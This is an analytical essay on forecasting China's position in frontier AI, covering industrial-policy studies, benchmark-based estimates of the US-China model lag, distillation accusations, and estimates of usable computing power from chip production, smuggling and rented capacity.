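In *Innovation Policies and Inventors’ Productivity*, Liu, Moshirian and colleagues used patents to compare countries. They followed AI inventors in 42 countries before and after their governments adopted national AI policies, and compared each inventor's change with that of inventors in countries that did not yet have one. They called a patent novel if its text had little in common with other AI patents of its time.

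After a policy, inventors produced more novel patents, and these made up a larger share of their work. But relative to the comparison group, they produced fewer patents overall, and each was cited by fewer later patents on average. Output began to recover after about three years, especially for breakthrough patents.

The fall is relative to inventors in countries without a policy. If inventors in a country with a policy go from 2.0 patents each to 2.2, while inventors elsewhere go from 2.0 to 2.6, the estimated effect of the policy is minus 0.4, even though output rose. A forecaster who saw patent numbers lag soon after a new AI policy might conclude that the policy had failed, when inventors had only moved to riskier projects.

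Liu and colleagues found that novel patents were more likely than others both to become breakthroughs and to receive no citations at all. Most of the novel AI patents that the American government funded never became breakthroughs. Both novelty and output fell in several European countries, possibly because their policies relied more on rules and guidance. The study can't show whether any country came closer to building frontier models, because companies may publish their best methods in papers or keep them secret instead of patenting them.

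### Waste as the price of finding winners

Defenders of industrial policy can accept nearly all the evidence of waste. They can argue that nobody knows in advance which firm will succeed, so a government has to back many and expect most to fail. One success on the scale of YMTC might then be worth many failures. Studies of average productivity can't refute this argument, because one exceptional company hardly changes an average over thousands.

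Failed projects are a reasonable price for finding a successful one only if the government could not have avoided the failures cheaply. Suppose a country backs 20 projects that cost 10 billion yuan each and have a 5% chance of success. It spends 200 billion yuan for a 64% chance of at least one success. If careful checks let it choose ten projects with a 10% chance each, it has a 65% chance for half the money. Dongxihu's 8.2 billion yuan for HSMC wasn't a reasonable price, because a few phone calls would have exposed the founder.

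The projects also have to differ from each other. If 20 cities copy the same plan and compete for the same engineers, their projects are likely to fail for the same reasons. SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies* reports that cities often imitate each other's choice of industries, that the imitating cities adapt their policies less to local conditions, and that firms in those cities have lower revenue, profits and productivity.

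*Picking winners in China* tested the argument with data on subsidised and unsubsidised firms. Subsidies promoted innovation in higher-technology industries but reduced firms' economic performance in both higher- and lower-technology ones. The study found no support for the hope that a few big innovators would make up for the rest. This is a serious objection to the policy as a use of public money. A forecaster has the narrower question of whether a country will have a frontier laboratory, which is possible even if the country pays far too much for it.

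A firm can gain market share without having better technology, so China's large share of world markets doesn't prove that the search has worked, as its defenders sometimes claim it does. Branstetter and colleagues cite research on Chinese shipbuilding by Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, who concluded that subsidies greatly increased output and world market share but did little for innovation or long-term profits. Price cuts also work best when products are nearly interchangeable. The OECD gives solar panels and batteries as examples, and contrasts them with aircraft and advanced chips. A cheap solar panel can replace a slightly better one on most roofs, but a slower chip at half the price isn't always adequate for frontier training.

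### Why scandals are a biased sample

Journalists and prosecutors don't choose cases at random. Suppose a country subsidises 100 projects, of which 10 are frauds, 30 are honest failures and 60 work. Newspapers cover eight of the frauds, six of the honest failures and six of the successes. Someone who read only about those 20 projects would think that 40% of all the subsidised projects were frauds, when only 10% were.

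In China, the number of scandals also depends on politics. Fang and colleagues counted articles in official provincial newspapers that had "anti-corruption" in their titles, and found a sharp jump in 2012, when Xi's campaign began. The campaign removed two top provincial officials that year and seven in 2014. Corruption is unlikely to have more than tripled in two years. The government had decided to pursue it, and the newspapers it controls reported it.

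Subsidies can become better targeted after a scandal. In the provinces where the campaign removed top officials, later subsidies went more often to firms with good research records. A forecaster who lowered a province's forecast after its governor's arrest might have done so just as its subsidies were improving.

Publicity can also make results look better than they are. Local governments that discover fraud may keep quiet about it, as an investor told 36Kr after HSMC's collapse, and officials advertise the projects that succeed. So a forecaster can't correct for publicity by assuming that things are always better than the news suggests. A much safer method is to list everything a programme funded and find out what became of each project. Despite their faults, the studies by Beraja and colleagues and Branstetter and colleagues come closer to this than any collection of scandals.

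### Which details make a subsidy informative

Suppose two cities each announce 10 billion yuan for AI chips. One lends the money at low interest to a newly registered company and orders its own agencies to buy whatever the company makes. The other gives tax relief to several established chip designers that compete for the same customers. The second announcement is much better evidence that good chips will follow, even though the totals are the same.

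The recipient matters most, particularly what it had achieved before the subsidy. A chip designer with paying customers has already done something an impostor probably couldn't. Forecasters should still consider young firms. Branstetter and colleagues note earlier research in which subsidies increased research and innovation most at small, young companies, which find it hardest to raise money elsewhere. For these firms, the engineers' previous work may be the best available record.

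Results in the OECD study also varied with the form of the subsidy. Only tax relief tended to go with better results, including higher profits and, by one of the two methods, faster productivity growth. Cheap loans did worst, probably because governments often use them to rescue failing companies, although this was less true in China, where such loans are routine. Tax relief may look good partly because only profitable firms can use much of it. That also makes it a poor way to help an AI laboratory that spends heavily for years before it makes a profit, so a laboratory's lack of tax relief shouldn't count against it.

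Competition seems to help as well. The OECD cites work by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, who found that Chinese industrial policy between 1998 and 2007 raised productivity growth when it supported competitive sectors. A forecaster can check whether several firms can qualify for a subsidy and whether a firm loses it when a rival does better. Firms also face pressure from customers who can buy elsewhere, but not from a captive buyer such as a city agency.

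These details matter less once outsiders can measure what the money produced. They can measure a chip's speed, power consumption and transistor density, and ask what share of the chips on each silicon wafer work. Forecasters learned more about Chinese chipmaking from SMIC's 2023 phone chip than from the size of any fund, because engineers could buy the phone and take the chip apart. The closest equivalent for an AI laboratory is to test its models.

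## What tests of a country's best models show

Test scores are the most direct evidence of frontier capability that outsiders can get, because a developer has to build a model that solves the problems to score well. Registering companies, announcing a fund or widening the definition of the AI industry doesn't raise a model's score, though developers have other ways to inflate it.

A forecaster should look at a country's best few models, because a single model's score may reflect luck or the work of a team that could break up. Gul (2026) argues in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that China's strength is its large number of strong laboratories, while the United States relies on three. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), noted in November 2025 that more and more Chinese companies were building models near the country's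 best. In April 2026 the top models from Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) were within two points of each other on an index compiled by Epoch AI, a difference equal to less than two months of progress. Having many strong laboratories makes it more likely that at least one in China will stay close to the frontier, but it doesn't by itself bring any of them close.

### How to turn a score into a lag

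Epoch's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, into one score. To find how far behind China is on a given day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model's score and finds the last day when the best American model scored no higher. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal.

lag = today − last day when the best American model was no better than today's best Chinese model

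Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. The best American models had stayed at about 150 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, on 18 November 2025. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind.

Because progress comes in jumps, the estimated lag depends on how it is measured. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and a forecaster who accepted that as a match for Kimi K2.6 would get a lag of more than eight months. Another method divides the gap in scores by the frontier's average pace, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year since September 2024. On the day Kimi K2.6 came out, the best American model on the index scored 157.7, which was 6.1 points higher. At that pace, the gap equals 5.3 months.

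The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which by itself is consistent with a lag of anywhere from zero to more than eight months. But the intervals for the leading American models also extend seven or eight points upwards, so the models probably share much of this uncertainty, and it affects the comparison less than Kimi K2.6's interval alone suggests.

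Some reports give the gap as a percentage instead. Stanford's annual AI Index put it at 2.7% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9% for May and 6% for June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October. The sources probably used different tests, so combining their figures into one series could falsely suggest that the gap tripled in a month and then shrank again.

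Percentage gaps also depend on where a scale starts, while lags in months don't. Kimi K2.6 scored 3.9% below the best American model. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the gap would be 10.6%, even though the models would be just as far apart in ability.

### Estimates for China in 2026

By Epoch AI's measure, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models were seven months behind on average. The lag ranged from four to 14 months and was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

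Epoch AI reports that in early 2026 the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones on average, and eight points lower. This comparison is a fair guide to China's position because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. At the frontier's average pace, an eight-point gain would take nearly seven months. The lag was shorter because American models had gained almost eight points between mid-November and early March.

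CAISI gets a longer lag. In April CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI used a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together:

probability of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^−(model's ability − task's difficulty))

It fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then put the models on a scale where every 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, each with a 95% margin of error of 28 points. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would have an 86% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro had a 30% chance of solving.

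The choice of tests affects the estimated lag much more than the margin of error does. If GPT-5 was level with DeepSeek's model, the American frontier had risen by about 460 points in eight and a half months, so the 28-point margin equals only about two weeks of progress. On the tests DeepSeek itself reported, its model matched American models that were only two months old.

In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, matched GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found leading Chinese open-weight models level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the institute had estimated the gap at six to ten months.

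On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, a much larger model, and estimates of the gap diverged further. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) used early results to calculate a provisional score of 155.5 on Epoch's index, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2, which put Kimi K3 about five months behind. On an index from the company Artificial Analysis, it was less than two months behind.

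| Who measured | What they compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 | 7 on average |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, early 2026 | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | about 6 |
| UK institute, reported by NDTV | Leading Chinese open-weight models, 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01, on Epoch's index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
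| scaling01, on Artificial Analysis's index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 |

Most of these estimates lie between four and eight months. In May 2025, Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* estimated that the gap was three to six months and shrinking. If the gap has shrunk since then, the change is smaller than the variation between methods.

All these figures are backward-looking. They measure how long ago American developers reached China's current level. A forecaster may care more about how long Chinese developers will take to reach America's current level, which can be longer if the leader has sped up. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and scaling01 projected from trend lines on Epoch's index that Chinese models would match it in March 2027. That 11-month lag is about twice the backward-looking one, but it is much less certain because the projection assumes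 that both countries' recent pace will continue.

### Where other countries stand

Epoch AI's data to the end of 2025 also include some French and Emirati models. Mistral Medium 3, a French model from May 2025, scored 134.9, with a wide uncertainty interval of 124.9 to 136.5. American models had passed that score about eight months earlier, in September 2024, and the best Chinese models of the time scored more than four points higher. Falcon-40B, an Emirati model from May 2023, scored 101.7, about 24 points below GPT-4. These scores are too old to show where either country stands now.

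Britain's position depends on how the compiler assigns companies to countries. In its 2025 data, Epoch AI listed Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, as both American and British. This gave Britain a share in Gemini 3 Pro, the highest-scoring model on the index at the end of that year. Epoch's 2026 data lists the company's models as only American, so Britain lost its place at the frontier without any change in what its engineers could do.

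### What can distort a score

A developer can tune a model to a public benchmark by training it on the questions, on close copies of them, or on many similar tasks. The scores in CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 show why it is hard to tell whether a result comes from such tuning or from something else.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public, fixing software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
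| PortBench (private, rewriting software in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| ExploitBench (public, attacking software) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (public, school mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |

GLM-5.2 was six points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test of software repair and 36 points behind on the private one. We would expect this if Z.ai had tuned its model to the public test. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 went from six points ahead of GPT-5.5 to 17 behind, so the pattern isn't unique to Chinese developers. The two tests also require different skills. And GLM-5.2 did badly on ExploitBench, even though its tasks are public. Every model scored close to full marks on the mathematics test, so it could not show a large gap between them.

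The set-up of a test can matter as much as its questions. CAISI ran its mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai had recommended, and found that scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. That drop is larger than the gap between GLM-5.2 and any of the American models on those tests. For agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, CAISI ran every model in the same software with fixed budgets. The fixed budgets stop a developer from getting a better score by using more computing time, but a model may do worse in unfamiliar software than in its developer's own.

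CAISI also has a stake in the result. In an earlier CAISI announcement, its parent agency describes it as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". CAISI made bias less of a concern by committing to a list of tests before seeing DeepSeek's results, using the developers' recommended settings, and reproducing some of the scores that DeepSeek and Z.ai had published. Outsiders still can't check the results of its private tests.

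Unreleased models can make China's lag look shorter than it is. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. If American laboratories typically keep a model for six weeks before release and Chinese ones for two, the true lag is about a month longer than the gap between release dates. This adjustment is a guess, because developers in both countries rarely say when they finished a model.

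The choice of tasks explains most of the disagreement over Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that testers at Arena, which ranks models by comparing their answers, put Kimi K3 ahead of the best American models at building the visible parts of websites. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. In Moonshot's published results, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 test vision or agent work and none tests cyber skills or advanced mathematics. In Epoch's early results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

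Fedasiuk's conclusion is therefore reasonable for web design but too strong for frontier capability as a whole. Arena's result is useful to a company choosing a model for its website, but a forecaster needs tests that cover many skills, including those the developer left out.

### Distillation

Even an accurate score can overstate a country's ability to lead if its developers achieved it by distilling a stronger foreign model. In distillation, a developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. It can also use the stronger model to grade the new model's answers. The new model's abilities are real, but, as with a model built on foreign weights, part of the progress depends on someone else having made the stronger model first.

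Suppose the leading country's models improve by 14 points a year on a test. A follower that distils them stays about six points, or five months, behind, but would improve by only eight points a year on its own. If the leader cut off all access, the follower would be about 12 points behind after a year, and its lag would have doubled to ten months. Forecasters could not have predicted this slowdown from the follower's test scores before the cut-off.

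On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, The Decoder reports. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Many developers do use it, and it isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

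People who follow the companies disagree about how much of the narrower gap distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several. All three may have had reasons to favor the view they gave. Gradient Flow, an AI newsletter, argues that developers who rely too heavily on distillation limit how capable their models can become.

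The test results don't settle whether Chinese laboratories copied American models. The Decoder thinks Kimi K3's weakness at cyberattacks supports the accusations. This makes sense if American models refuse to answer such questions, leaving little for a student model to copy, but a company that had focused on web design would show the same weakness. scaling01 notes that the Chinese laboratories' scores on Artificial Analysis's index have risen faster than the American ones' since the autumn of 2025, which could mean they are distilling more. But the blogger admits that following is easier than leading and that the labs may have tuned their models to the index. On the other hand, Kimi K3 beat every American model at some tasks, which would be surprising if Moonshot had only imitated them.

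When a model may have been distilled, a forecaster should count it fully as evidence that its country can follow closely, but give it less weight as evidence that the country could take the lead.

### Tests that are hard to inflate

Private questions make it much harder to tune a model to a benchmark, because a developer can't train on tasks it has never seen. They work best with open-weight models, which testers can run themselves. CAISI downloaded the weights of DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models and ran them on servers it controlled, so neither company saw the questions. It reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, where a dishonest company might be able to record the questions and train on them later. A private benchmark therefore needs new tasks from time to time.

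Results on long tasks run by outsiders are also hard to fake. In July the British and American institutes had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step test that takes a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the strongest American models averaged step 28.5.

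Long tasks reveal differences in reliability that are hard to see on short questions. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and one that does so 95% of the time would look almost equal on a test of single steps, but the first would complete 32 steps in a row 72% of the time and the second only 19%.

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six and seven times for the two best American models. Ten attempts are too few for a precise success rate, so the average number of steps is better evidence. The network also had no human defenders, and the task covers only one field. The result does not establish a general lag, but it does contradict the claim that China had caught up in everything.

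Similar results from several of a team's models are much better evidence that the team is capable than a single result, which could come from luck or a one-off trick. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was nearly seven months behind when it came out in November 2025, and Kimi K2.6 was five months behind the following April, by Epoch's scores and rule. Kimi K3 was about five months behind by scaling01's estimate. These three results, which came within nine months, don't rule out distillation, because a team can distil a new American model each time.

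Future releases could help show how much distillation mattered. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation. If the lag grows after American companies block access, distillation probably mattered a great deal. But a chip shortage would slow the same laboratories at the same time, making the two effects hard to separate.

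## What usable computing power shows

Computing power is a better guide than test scores to what developers will build next, because test scores describe existing models and developers have to install chips before they can train new models. The relevant measure is usable compute, which is the computing power that one developer can apply to one training run or service after losses to faults, idle time and fragmentation.

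In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) measured how closely performance follows compute in 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. At the frontier, training compute explained 80% to 90% of performance on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Across all the models, ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%.

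Better methods weaken the link between compute and capability, mostly below the frontier. Over the same period, advances shared across the field made each unit of compute about 7.5 times as effective. Models from the same company also differed in efficiency by a factor of about 40. A country with few chips can therefore match an older frontier model, and a single model can do much better than expected from its compute. But training compute at the frontier grew by a factor of roughly 5,000, far more than the gain from better methods. The study counts only the compute behind each finished model, so it can't measure how much developers gain from having spare chips for experiments.

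### How much training a cluster can do

A forecaster can estimate the size of a training run from four numbers:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful training work. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that can each perform 8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, gets 35% utilisation and trains for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

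100,000 × (8 × 10¹⁴) × 0.35 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations

If the same 100,000 chips are split evenly among 100 unconnected sites, each site can perform only 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model with 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. At 35% utilisation, that is about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. One small site would need nearly five months to train a model like V3, which dates from 2024, while a single cluster of all the chips could complete a training run 60 times as large in 90 days. The small sites could still answer users' questions or run experiments, and developers can connect nearby sites with fast fibre links.

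Chipmakers publish peak speeds, but outsiders can rarely observe utilisation, the share of that speed a developer actually gets. Hardware faults reduce it. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 will have a failure about every 26 minutes, and if each failure stops the run for five minutes, the developer loses about a sixth of its time. Poor software can reduce utilisation much further. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

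Networking also affects usable computing power, because chips sit idle while they wait for data. Huawei's newest system is meant to link up to 8,192 chips. The company advertises how much data each chip can send into the network, but it hasn't published the figures needed to work out how much reaches a distant chip.

### What the leading laboratories use

Analysts compare chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates in this unit for five American developers at the end of 2025, covering research, training and serving users.

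| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five laboratories together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. By then chip companies had sold about 20 million worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but some were not yet installed. If chips start running three months after they are sold, about 16 million were running and the five laboratories used 38% of them. If the delay is six months, the share was 51%. Much of the rest ran cloud services and systems such as the one that selects Instagram posts, so a national total would include a lot of computing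 power that no frontier laboratory could use.

ChinaTalk estimates that China had about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in total, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. OpenAI alone used more than 60% as much. If the largest Chinese developer had a fifth of the Chinese total, it would have about a third as much as OpenAI. OpenAI's compute has been growing at least fourfold a year, so it would have passed that level nine or ten months earlier. Most of the test-based estimates put Chinese models four to eight months behind. The lag in models could be shorter because of efficient methods or distillation, or because the largest Chinese developer has more than a fifth of the total.

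### How many AI chips Huawei can make

A factory prints many copies of a circuit on a silicon disc, called a wafer, and cuts it into separate pieces, called dies. An AI chip usually combines one or more dies with several stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Output therefore depends on whichever runs out first:

chips = the smaller of (wafers × dies per wafer × yield / dies per chip) and (memory stacks / stacks per chip)

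Suppose a factory uses 10,000 wafers a month for AI chips and gets 140 dies from each, with a yield (the share of dies that work) of 40%. It makes 6.7 million working dies a year, enough for almost 3.4 million chips with two dies each. But if each chip needs four memory stacks and the country can obtain only 2 million stacks a year, it can finish just 500,000 chips.

Huawei has a similar problem with memory. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and thought 20,000 would be enough for millions of Ascend dies. It expected SMIC to stop being the bottleneck soon, but Chinese memory makers were only beginning to produce high-bandwidth memory.

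Outsiders have to guess the yield, which falls quickly as dies get larger because larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of dies work at 137 square millimetres, a typical size for a phone chip, only 12% would work at 800. At the same defect rate, 18% would work at 665 square millimetres and 35% at 400. Those are roughly the die sizes of Huawei's leading AI chips of 2025 and 2026, so a better yield is a likely reason for the smaller design. Timing is also uncertain. JP Morgan estimates, as cited by Tom's Hardware, that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend processor, compared with about three at TSMC.

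Published estimates of Huawei's output differ widely. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, collects several for 2025.

| Who estimated | Year | Finished chips |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, for all of China | 2025 | 200,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, reported by McGuire | 2025 | 200,000–300,000 |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, reported by McGuire | 2025 | 300,000–400,000 |
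| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 |
| McGuire, median and high cases | 2026 | 1 million and 2 million |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million |

Part of the disagreement is about memory. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but would lack the memory to finish most of the chips. Counting each die as a finished chip would have overstated output at least fivefold. Epoch AI's later estimate allows for a large stockpile of foreign memory and for smuggling.

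The comparison with Nvidia is much less sensitive to these assumptions. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Huawei chips for 2026 equals 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The extremes of the ranges would raise that only to 6%. McGuire's high case gives about 4%. He wants to keep American export controls, and a small Huawei share supports his argument that they work, but he deliberately used generous assumptions about Huawei's production.

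Peak speed may even overstate Huawei's performance. Its Ascend 910C has nearly 80% of an H100's speed on paper, but DeepSeek's researchers got only 60% in practice, McGuire reports. Huawei compares somewhat better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth, which matters more when a model is answering users. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would reach about 1% of Nvidia's output in 2028 measured by peak speed and 3.2% measured by bandwidth.

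### Chinese chips with foreign parts

Many Ascend chips are poor evidence of what Chinese factories can do because they contain dies made by TSMC. According to McGuire, TSMC made nearly 3 million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024, in breach of export controls. Epoch AI says Huawei used a company called Sophgo to buy the wafers, which cost about $500 million. Each Ascend 910C contains two dies, so 3 million dies would be enough for up to 1.5 million 910Cs. When engineers took a 910C apart, they found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

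Suppose a company ships 800,000 chips in a year, 600,000 of them with dies from a foreign stockpile. Its domestic suppliers can support only the other 200,000. If the stockpile runs out and domestic suppliers double their output the next year, shipments will still fall by half, to 400,000.

Huawei's 2026 output also depends on foreign memory. Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips use memory that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. Most of these are 910Cs, which have a higher peak speed than Huawei's newer chips, so chips with foreign memory supply more than 40% of the year's computing power. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, so a forecaster who extends Huawei's growth from 800,000 chips to 1.5 million is assuming that Huawei can find another stockpile.

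### Imports, smuggling and rented chips

Company filings are the best evidence of legal imports. Epoch AI works out how many chips went to China from Nvidia's reported revenue, about 13% of which came from there in 2024. Chinese customers spent almost $18 billion on the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with export controls. At roughly $12,000 each, that makes 1.5 million chips. Because each has about 15% of an H100's peak speed, they add up to about 220,000 H100-equivalents.

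Forecasters should count exported chips when they arrive, because permission to export them is much weaker evidence of usable computing power. A US rule of January 2026 could allow the sale of up to one million chips to China, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). One million H200s, which match the H100 in peak speed, would exceed Huawei's output for the year. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the company's market share in China fell to zero.

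Smuggled chips don't appear in filings as sales to China. *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates their number in two ways. The first takes the chips described as missing or diverted in indictments and press reports, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scales that total up to account for undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by how much each sells. Combining the two gives 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI allows for anywhere from 10% to 80%.

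Customs data can reveal suspicious routes. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the gap, but some of it could be innocent, for example if Malaysian servers went through Singapore and the two customs offices recorded different countries.

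Procurement records are more specific but cover very little of the trade in restricted chips. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The records identify the buyers and suppliers, so they are good evidence that restricted chips reach China. They are almost no help in estimating how many do, because smugglers have good reason to avoid public tenders.

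Rented chips are the hardest to count. In March 2025 Chinese engineers carried hard drives full of data to Malaysia to build models on Nvidia chips there, and planned to bring the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). Despite ChinaTalk's doubts about network delays, Chinese companies can probably use distant chips for large training runs, because once the data is in the building, the chips mostly exchange information with each other.

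King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure assumes they rent everything available, and King thinks the lower one is more realistic. Rented chips can train a frontier model as well as owned chips can, but they are weaker evidence of what China could train in five years because the US government could cut off access.

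### Why country shares differ

| Source | United States | China | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, customs records since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | Chips by the country where they ended up |
| MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter | 75% | 15% | "Frontier AI compute" in 2025–26 |
| ChinaTalk, share of chips sold | not given | 14% (range 9–24%) | Chips in China and chips rented abroad |

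Most of the difference between 10% and 14% comes from the rented chips. Without them, ChinaTalk's estimate falls to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 9% of the world total. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) likewise warns that a machine's location doesn't determine who uses it. Epoch AI's separate figures for chip ownership exclude smuggled chips. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese data as a lower bound because the data include only verified systems.

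ChinaTalk made a second estimate from demand. It calculated that China needs at least 558,000 H100-equivalents for all its AI work, after allowing for idle time. It then assumed that only 20% of the chips China has bought are working at any moment, and divided the 558,000 by 20% to get 2.8 million. This method seems to allow for idle time twice, so its match with the first estimate is weaker evidence than it looks. Using only the 20% allowance would give about 1.4 million.

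### Checking a data centre from above

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images to track a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. In March 2026 one building had its cooling towers, but no vapour was rising from them and a crane still stood over the roof, so Epoch AI didn't count it as fully running. By May the fans were turning and cars were parked outside. In August the site had about 170 megawatts of computing equipment, which Epoch AI converts to 81,000 H100-equivalents.

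Satellite images can show when a building went up and roughly how much heat it can remove, but not which chips are inside. Epoch AI infers the chips from Huawei's ownership and what was available at the time. It also assumes that 76% of the racks are full, the reported figure for the surrounding district. At 60%, the estimate would drop to 64,000. Power alone isn't enough to estimate computing capacity, because OpenAI gets about twice as many H100-equivalents per megawatt.

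In theory, Horinger could carry out the 90-day training run in the example above. But its buildings are in separate zones, and satellite images can't show whether one network connects them. The site has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

### Company spending and state subsidies

McGuire reports that American cloud companies were investing about seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and Goldman Sachs expected the ratio to reach nine to one by 2027. He attributes the difference mainly to export controls, which leave Chinese companies with few advanced chips to buy. If he is right, Chinese companies are spending less because chips are scarce, not because they lack money or ambition, and their spending could rise quickly if the controls were relaxed.

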